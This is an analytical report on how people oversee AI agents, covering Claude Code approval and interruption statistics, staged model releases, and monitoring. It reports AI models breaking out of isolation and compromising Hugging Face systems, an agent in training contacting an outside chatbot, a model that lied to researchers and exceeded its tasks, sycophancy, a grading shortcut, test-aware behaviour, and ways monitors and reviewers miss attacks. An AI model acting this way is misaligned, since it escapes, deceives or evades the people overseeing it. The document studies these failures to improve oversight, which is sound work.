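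Part of the rise in interruptions may come from how Anthropic counts them. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by rejecting the request, which doesn't count as an interruption. Anthropic later reported that users reject 3% of requests. If a manually approved turn contains ten requests and rejections are independent, about 26% of those turns include at least one rejection. Moving another 20% of all turns to automatic approval would remove rejections from about 5% of all turns, more than the 4-point rise in interruptions. With three requests per turn, it would remove them from less than 2%. Experienced users could therefore be stepping in either more or less often overall.

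Most of the common reasons people interrupt AI agents have little to do with danger. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause and found that in 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic doesn't count those separately. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found similar motives among people using agents that browse the web. Some stepped in when the agent was about to buy toothpaste because they hadn't told it which brand they wanted.

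Better data could distinguish monitoring from inattention:

| Evidence | If experienced users are monitoring | If their attention has lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Delay between the agent's first wrong step and the interruption | Stays short | Grows with experience |
| Seeded errors in automatically approved sessions | Users stop most of them before they take effect | Users stop few, or stop them too late |
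| Turns that users interrupt | Mostly turns with a real mistake | Mostly turns that are slow or visibly stuck |

Anthropic could measure the delay from its own logs, but someone would have to identify the wrong steps without relying on interruptions. Otherwise the analysis would include only the mistakes users noticed.

### Correcting the agent after it has finished

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions with AI agents from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. These early adopters may not be typical, but the data don't come from a company that builds agents. The developers interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, a rate that stayed stable over time. Far more often, they waited for the agent to finish and then objected. About 46% of prompts led to a correction, a rejection or a report of failure, as classified by a language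 model.

These users were clearly paying some attention, but mostly to finished work. Checking finished work is usually soon enough for unreleased code, but a refund clerk who objects after the agent has finished may be too late to stop the payment.

Complaints were also a poor guide to hidden flaws, and even users who object to half of what an agent does can miss the most serious ones. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back about equally often whether the agent had written all of the code or none of it. Yet an automated scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, compared with 0.15 where people and the agent shared the work and 0.12 where people wrote it all. The projects may have differed in other ways, and scanners raise false alarms.

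Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. In the public logs, however, the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Before relying on an agent to ask when it is unsure, an organisation should test this on its own work.

### How often a person was involved

Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built on its models. It sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single action such as reading a file or sending an email. Claude judged from the surrounding text that 73% had a human in the loop in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible.

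"In the loop" has a looser meaning here than approving each action. Anthropic calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. But a customer may also review the agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't observe. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, but mistakes are probably also hardest to spot afterwards in complex tasks.

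The 0.8% figure is a share of actions, and agents take many actions per task. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, about 55% of tasks with 100 actions would include at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, which would lower that share. The sample also gives most weight to long tasks, so a programming agent that makes 100 file edits counts 100 times as much as an agent that sends one email.

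The two percentages also don't show how often anyone checked the irreversible actions. A company could have people involved in 73% of its agent's actions and still have no one check the payments the agent makes.

### Rejected plans and approved commands

The rejection rates given earlier for Claude Code, 39% for plans and 3% for single actions, come from figures Anthropic published in August 2026. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier approval rate of 93% for single actions. If Anthropic measured both in the same way, rejections of single actions fell from 7% to 3%, either because the agent improved or because people read its requests less closely.

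Anthropic suspects that many users approve requests by reflex. That is plausible, but an override rate of 3% is weak evidence for it. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, users who reject 30 in 1,000 need only one of those rejections to stop it.

People seem to regard deciding what to do as their own job, which fits the contrast with plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and had a model list the decisions in each one. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but only 20% of those on how to do it. Users who leave the choice of commands to the agent have little basis for rejecting a particular command.

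Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with users who were experts in the subject ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of those with novices. Novices also gave up more often. These results make it more plausible that some users intervene skilfully, but knowing a subject isn't the same as having experience with the agent. The study also didn't track what happened to the code afterwards.

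Many users have chosen settings that leave them with very few permission requests. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a permission request. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules almost as broad, such as one that allows any Python program, which could delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The 3% rejection rate therefore covers only the requests that users still received.

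*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes an "always allow" button as the most common remedy for approval fatigue in products and the worst for long-term security. Each click permanently expands what the agent may do without asking. If a user clicks it on Monday to let the agent run a harmless test in Python, the agent can also run any Python program it writes on Friday without approval.

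More careful rules may not prevent agents from overreaching. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The rules people wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action themselves or having a model review each one.

Accident reports show the harm that can result when user review fails, but not how often this happens. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let actions run without approval. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do, and a few reports involved both problems. For example, even a user who carefully read a request to run "python3 setup.py" couldn't tell from it what the command would do, because that depends on what the script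 contains.

Other companies have published much less. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses a small model to review actions that its other safeguards don't cover. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the model blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. Gomes and McPeak also report that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once, meaning that the product stops to ask the user, so this figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 9%. These figures show that people have fewer requests to answer, but they don't measure whether the model blocks the right actions.

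### Why the flagged sessions are not a fair trial

Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions described earlier that used manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. All the flagged sessions came from users who let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and separately rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

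Harm counted as serious from that level up, though the gap held at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode, so some may have picked manual approval because their work was dangerous. Manual sessions would then include more serious harm even if people reviewed commands better than the software did.

The flagging could also create the gap by itself. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and 24 in each do serious harm. If the safety systems flag 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions are harmful, although the two modes are equally safe. This could happen if a blocked command makes the safety systems more likely to flag a session, since the reviewer would then have prevented the harm in many of the flagged auto mode sessions. Flagging could also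 hide part of auto mode's advantage. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

The grading is also uncertain, because in a manual session the user has usually clicked to approve the harmful action, and the model had to grade whether the user had also asked for it. A small change in how it graded this could move many sessions into or out of the count. Anthropic's announcement doesn't report checking these grades against human judgement.

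In a fair trial, Anthropic would assign the modes at random and have graders examine a random sample of all sessions without knowing which mode each used. If serious harm occurred in one manual session in 10,000 and auto mode halved that rate, the trial would need about 470,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment with 1,053 testers avoided the selection problem by giving people and software the same commands, but the testers had nothing at stake.

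### What people do when they review

A log records that a user clicked "approve", but not whether the user read the request. In 2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

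People probably overstate their care in such surveys, as the pilots did after the false fire warning. Developers could check some answers against response times. Someone who approves a long command in half a second can't have read it, although someone who takes a minute may have been doing something else.

The interviews also cast some doubt on the idea that experienced users monitor their agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews with 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. They often noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, which fits the 17% of interruptions in Anthropic's data that involved slow or excessive work. Afterwards they relied on shortcuts:

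- They checked the agent's plan and assumed it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and that they "looked legit".

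These developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which made watching less necessary, and agents have since taken on longer ones. In Salerno and colleagues' survey a year later, 69% said they stayed involved during the work and would redirect or stop the agent if they had to. Someone can be willing to step in without watching, though. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers working on their own projects and identified seven stages of supervision, with waiting and monitoring as separate stages.

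People who supervise AI agents can rarely read everything the agents write. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a system of five cooperating agents that was asked a trivia question about which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. To answer it, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

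Passi and Singh also spent time in a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents do routine research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those results across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

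That session would count as a success in a usage log because the agent ran no dangerous command, the user had no reason to interrupt it and the result was right. The same method could give a badly wrong answer on another set of flies, and anyone who had checked only the first result would have good reason to trust the second.

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher checked this kind of work with a simple graph. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so if the two lines on the graph don't alternate, something is wrong. This check takes seconds and catches gross errors, but it misses some others. For example, Python numbers the first frame of a video 0, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers it 1. If an agent passes data between them without adjusting, every label shifts by one frame, and the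 graph still looks plausible.

Unlike most users, these researchers were looking for agents' mistakes as part of their job and had a known answer for each task. Passi and Singh argue that developers tend to give users ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval requests, but do less to help them understand what the agent has done. The laboratory cases support this, since a pause button would not have helped someone who saw nothing wrong.

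Logs can also make oversight look weaker than it is, because some of it happens outside the product. Anthropic says that engineers at Adobe and Nuro let Claude Code work in auto mode and then review the finished changes. The logs could record a whole night's work without one human approval, even though someone read the result the next morning. Baumann and colleagues could see some of this review because they linked each session to the code that developers later saved to their projects. Only 59% of the code the agents wrote survived, and people deleted most of the rest. A shop that uses an agent for refunds could likewise link the agent's log to the refunds that its accounts department later queries or reverses, which would reveal some of the mistakes that the clerk let through.

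## What AI developers' staged releases have shown

Usage logs show what people do with an agent after its release, but not why the developer thought it was ready. For that, outsiders mostly depend on the developer's own account, whose writers know the facts but have reasons to present them favorably. On 20 July 2026, for example, OpenAI said it had paused a long-running model, then restored limited internal access, and had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since. The next day OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident in which its models had compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The first statement covered one model's use by employees and may have been accurate, but anyone who read only that statement would have overestimated how well OpenAI was containing its models.

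Such accounts can show that a kind of failure happens and which check missed it, but not how often it happens, because the company chooses which cases to describe.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce spam and disinformation. It released a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) immediately, then larger ones with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, followed in November.

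Outside researchers studied the model between releases. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of text from the three larger versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The small difference between the top two scores made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. OpenAI also reported finding no strong evidence of misuse.

The credibility ratings were sensible evidence, because they measured the same property at each model size and were used to predict only the next size up. But OpenAI most feared harm from large volumes of text, and the credibility of a single text is of little use in predicting that harm. The lack of known misuse was even weaker evidence, because people who spread disinformation don't disclose which software they used.

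OpenAI also had less control over the stages than the schedule suggests. In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own model, the same size as the one OpenAI was withholding. OpenAI could not reverse any of its releases, because nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI began updating GPT-4o in ChatGPT, where it was the default model. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering people and endorsing their doubtful plans. Three days later OpenAI began a rollback that took about a day.

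In a review published that May, OpenAI said the update had done well in offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions before release, and in small live trials, in which some users received the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it decided to release the update based on the good test and trial results.

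During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the live trial then measured, in effect, whether users were pleased. People like being flattered, so flattery improved the results on both measures. A larger trial would have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence. A shop that judged its refund agent by customer satisfaction would have the same problem, because an agent that paid every claim would score well.

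OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a release even when other results were good, and to give testers' impressions more weight. The last change is harder to assess, because people remember the doubts that turned out to be right, and a single case doesn't show how often testers doubt a model that turns out fine. OpenAI would have to record testers' views before every release and compare them with what happened. The rollback also couldn't undo everything, since some people may already have acted on the flattering advice.

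### Danger before any release

An AI developer's earliest stage can be one of its most dangerous, unlike the refund shop's shadow mode, which is its safest stage because the agent's decisions have no effect. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* briefly describes the Hugging Face incident, which happened while OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests with some safeguards reduced to measure what its models could do. The models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

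The model that did most of this was for internal research only, so a safety test scheduled before public release would not have covered it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had already argued that testing before release does nothing about a model that misbehaves during training or internal use.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before an automated alert on 27 June. On-call staff looked into that alert and decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. The intrusion at Hugging Face then went unnoticed for about a week, Fortune (2026) reports.

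Monitoring therefore has two steps, and either can fail:

share of violations stopped = share flagged × share of flags that people act on in time.

A monitor that flags 90% of violations stops only 45% of them if staff dismiss half of those alerts. Staff who have seen many false alarms tend to dismiss real ones too.

Early stages can also affect later ones. Axios reports that OpenAI found training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which may have taught them to do it more. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. Laws written for products on the market may not cover such events. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the unreleased model that carried out most of the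 breach.

### OpenAI's three stages

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises them:

| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
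| Internal deployment | Employees, for ordinary work outside the isolated environments | The model's own alignment, automated classifiers, monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers, investigation of suspicious use afterwards |

OpenAI relies on isolation at first because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It says it keeps the research stage strict because the models haven't finished their safety training, researchers sometimes run them at a larger scale than customers do (10,000 agents worked together on one mathematical problem), and training involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually.

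OpenAI moves a model to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. Before internal deployment, the model must pass tests of alignment and of how easily its behaviour can be monitored. Some of these tests replay employees' past coding sessions to see what the new model would do. Internal deployment greatly increases risk because it gives the model access to the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's own source code. Before external release, OpenAI runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from internal use. Those alerts are probably the most informative part of the review because they come from real work, but the employees using the model aren't trying to misuse it.

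Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover every training run in which models used tools, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI has since extended the monitoring.

On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its research-stage safeguards, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added two independent barriers.

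That was much better than missing an intrusion for a week, but slower than OpenAI had said it would be. Under a rule it had set out a month earlier for the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If September's alert was in that class, they overran by about two hours. OpenAI has since introduced a control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This shortens the last step, but most of September's delay probably came from people deciding whether to give the order.

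### What Astra had to pass

Before the three stages were published, OpenAI had applied much of this approach to Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI can still release such a model, but it must have stronger safeguards first.

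| 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | What it held back or allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Paused internal work with Astra that fell short of new security standards |
| 18 August | It needed stronger evidence of alignment throughout training | Had paused some training for two weeks; kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | The new requirements for that run were in place | Restarted a large training run |
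| 1 September | Astra was Critical, but its safeguards were sufficient | Planned a release, with advanced cybersecurity uses limited to a small group of testers |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and the last two from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The pauses were expensive, and so was the monitoring, which OpenAI estimated used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI could have chosen cheaper measures if it only wanted to look careful. But only 25 days passed between the events in the first and last rows, and OpenAI itself set the threshold, chose most of the tests and judged the results.

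Some of those results are weaker than they look. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, an attacker who made eight would have about an even chance of getting at least one past the model. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers and investigates suspicious accounts.

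Another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. By the rule of three, even 100 tests without an attempt would be compatible with an attempt rate of up to 3%. The test also resembles a failure that OpenAI already knew about and had trained against, so the result is stronger evidence that OpenAI fixed this fault than that Astra had no others.

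OpenAI expected the first version of Astra's safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work than it wanted, and planned to loosen them later. Starting too strict is better than starting too loose, because most needless interruptions are easy to fix. But if OpenAI adjusts the safeguards mainly in response to complaints, they will end up letting too much through, because users complain about blocked work but not about missed attacks. Planting test attacks would show OpenAI how often the safeguards miss them.

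### The model that failed

Later in September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal story reporting that, during internal testing, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

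This is the clearest evidence among these cases that an exit criterion can stop a developer when stopping is costly. Gangwar adds that the model was expected to work without human help much better than its predecessor. That ability was presumably a large part of its commercial value, but it also made the faults more serious, since fewer people are around to notice a deception when an agent works alone.

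Outsiders can see from this case that one model fell below the bar, but not how strict the bar was, whether earlier models passed narrowly, or whether anyone adjusted the bar for them. If OpenAI retrains a model until the warning signs disappear, each further attempt makes a pass less convincing, for the reasons Bowman gave in his essay on bumpers.

### Mythos Preview and a smaller first audience

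Anthropic limited access to a model with similar abilities much more tightly. In April 2026 it announced that Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws and that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to about fifty organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

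OpenAI sold Astra widely but restricted what most customers could do with it, while Anthropic gave only fifty known organisations access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's method depends less on software that recognises dangerous requests, and mistakes by users are easier to trace. However, the developer learns less about misuse, because carefully chosen organisations will expose bugs and needless refusals, but few of them will keep trying to trick the model into doing harm, such as attacking a hospital.

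Anthropic planned to try out new safeguards on a less capable Opus model before making models as capable as Mythos widely available. Developers often introduce new safeguards and a more capable model together. Testing the safeguards first separates the two changes, and a failure would do less damage. The rate of false alarms should carry over fairly well from one model to the next. The catch rate is less certain to carry over, because attackers will work harder to misuse a more capable model.

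### One safeguard's own rollout

Safeguards go through stages too. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode was unproven when Anthropic introduced it in March 2026.

The first version was a preview on the Team plan that users had to switch on. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the reviewer might allow risky actions when the user's intentions were unclear or it knew too little about the user's systems, and recommended using it in isolated environments. Ji and colleagues later confirmed the first weakness in a test on ambiguous requests. Anthropic also published the reviewer's early error rates. Customers could therefore learn much about its limits while few of them depended on it.

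Auto mode became generally available in July. When Apollo Research retested the strengthened reviewer, it included attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Among these, the strengthened reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of the attacks that the earlier version had caught. Keeping some attacks secret was good practice, because otherwise the reviewer might only have learned to recognise Apollo's examples. Publishing the 2% figure was also good practice, since most companies would have reported only the improvement.

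On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans for individuals and teams. It remained optional for enterprise customers and on other companies' cloud platforms, to give administrators time to review the change. Anthropic said it had tried to determine whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That was a fair comparison for choosing the default, but it was a lenient exit criterion. The testers who stood in for average users stopped only 14% of dangerous commands, so a reviewer that stopped 20% would also have passed.

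The evidence published with this step varied in quality. In one independent test, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate was only 0.09%, or about two in 2,160 attempts if all three models faced the same 720. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. The models resisted these attacks well on their own, so the test provides almost no evidence about how well the reviewer works.

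Anthropic also described three harmful actions that auto mode had prevented inside the company, including a mass shutdown that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. These examples are useful, but without a record of the harmful actions auto mode missed, they can't show what share it catches. One customer, Gusto, reported that the reviewer blocked something in about 10% of sessions, which Anthropic took as evidence that it was useful without slowing legitimate tasks. Like an override rate, this figure doesn't show whether the blocks were correct.

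In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the same plans, and promised to email enterprise administrators before their organisations switched. It said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but the figures it had published were specific to Claude Code. The mistakes that arise in an app that handles someone's email and documents will differ from those in one that edits code, and an overreaching action may send a message that nobody can unsend.

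Anthropic could learn more from the staggered schedule than it has published so far. For some weeks after 14 August, new sessions on individual plans started in auto mode while enterprise sessions didn't. If serious harm became less common on individual plans but not on enterprise plans, the new default would be a likely cause. This comparison would avoid much of the bias in the flagged sessions, where users had picked their own mode. Anthropic would still have to grade a random sample of sessions from both groups, before and after the switch, and allow for other changes that affected only one group.

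### Assessors inside the company

OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside evaluators usually test the model but don't see the company's monitoring, alerts or decisions. The Hugging Face incident was an exception. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, to assess its models' behaviour. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two outside research organisations published their findings on the same day as the company.

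In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a more regular arrangement. Four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and examine its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The protocols cover disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

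Access of this kind could fill the largest gap in developers' reports, because an assessor on the premises can examine failures the company would not have chosen to describe. It doesn't make the assessor fully independent, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an earlier pilot with several companies, acknowledges this. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also gave them a "silent exit option", which lets a company withdraw without the public knowing, so the published assessments cover only the companies that were content to stay.

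METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to assessors and to the public. One useful standard would let assessors say publicly when a company has refused a request. Another would let them draw their own random sample of incidents and alerts, since the assessment isn't independent if the company picks the cases.

Even when assessors have full access, models may behave differently under test. When Apollo Research assessed Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, the model misbehaved much less than its predecessors. But its output also mentioned the possibility of being in a test far more often, and it sometimes wrote its reasoning as if evaluators would read it. This lowered Apollo's confidence in the improvement.

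Assessors can measure OpenAI's monitoring more directly than a model's intentions. They could insert records of known violations into the company's internal logs at times the staff don't expect, then count how many the software flags, how many of those flags lead someone to order a stop, and how long that takes.
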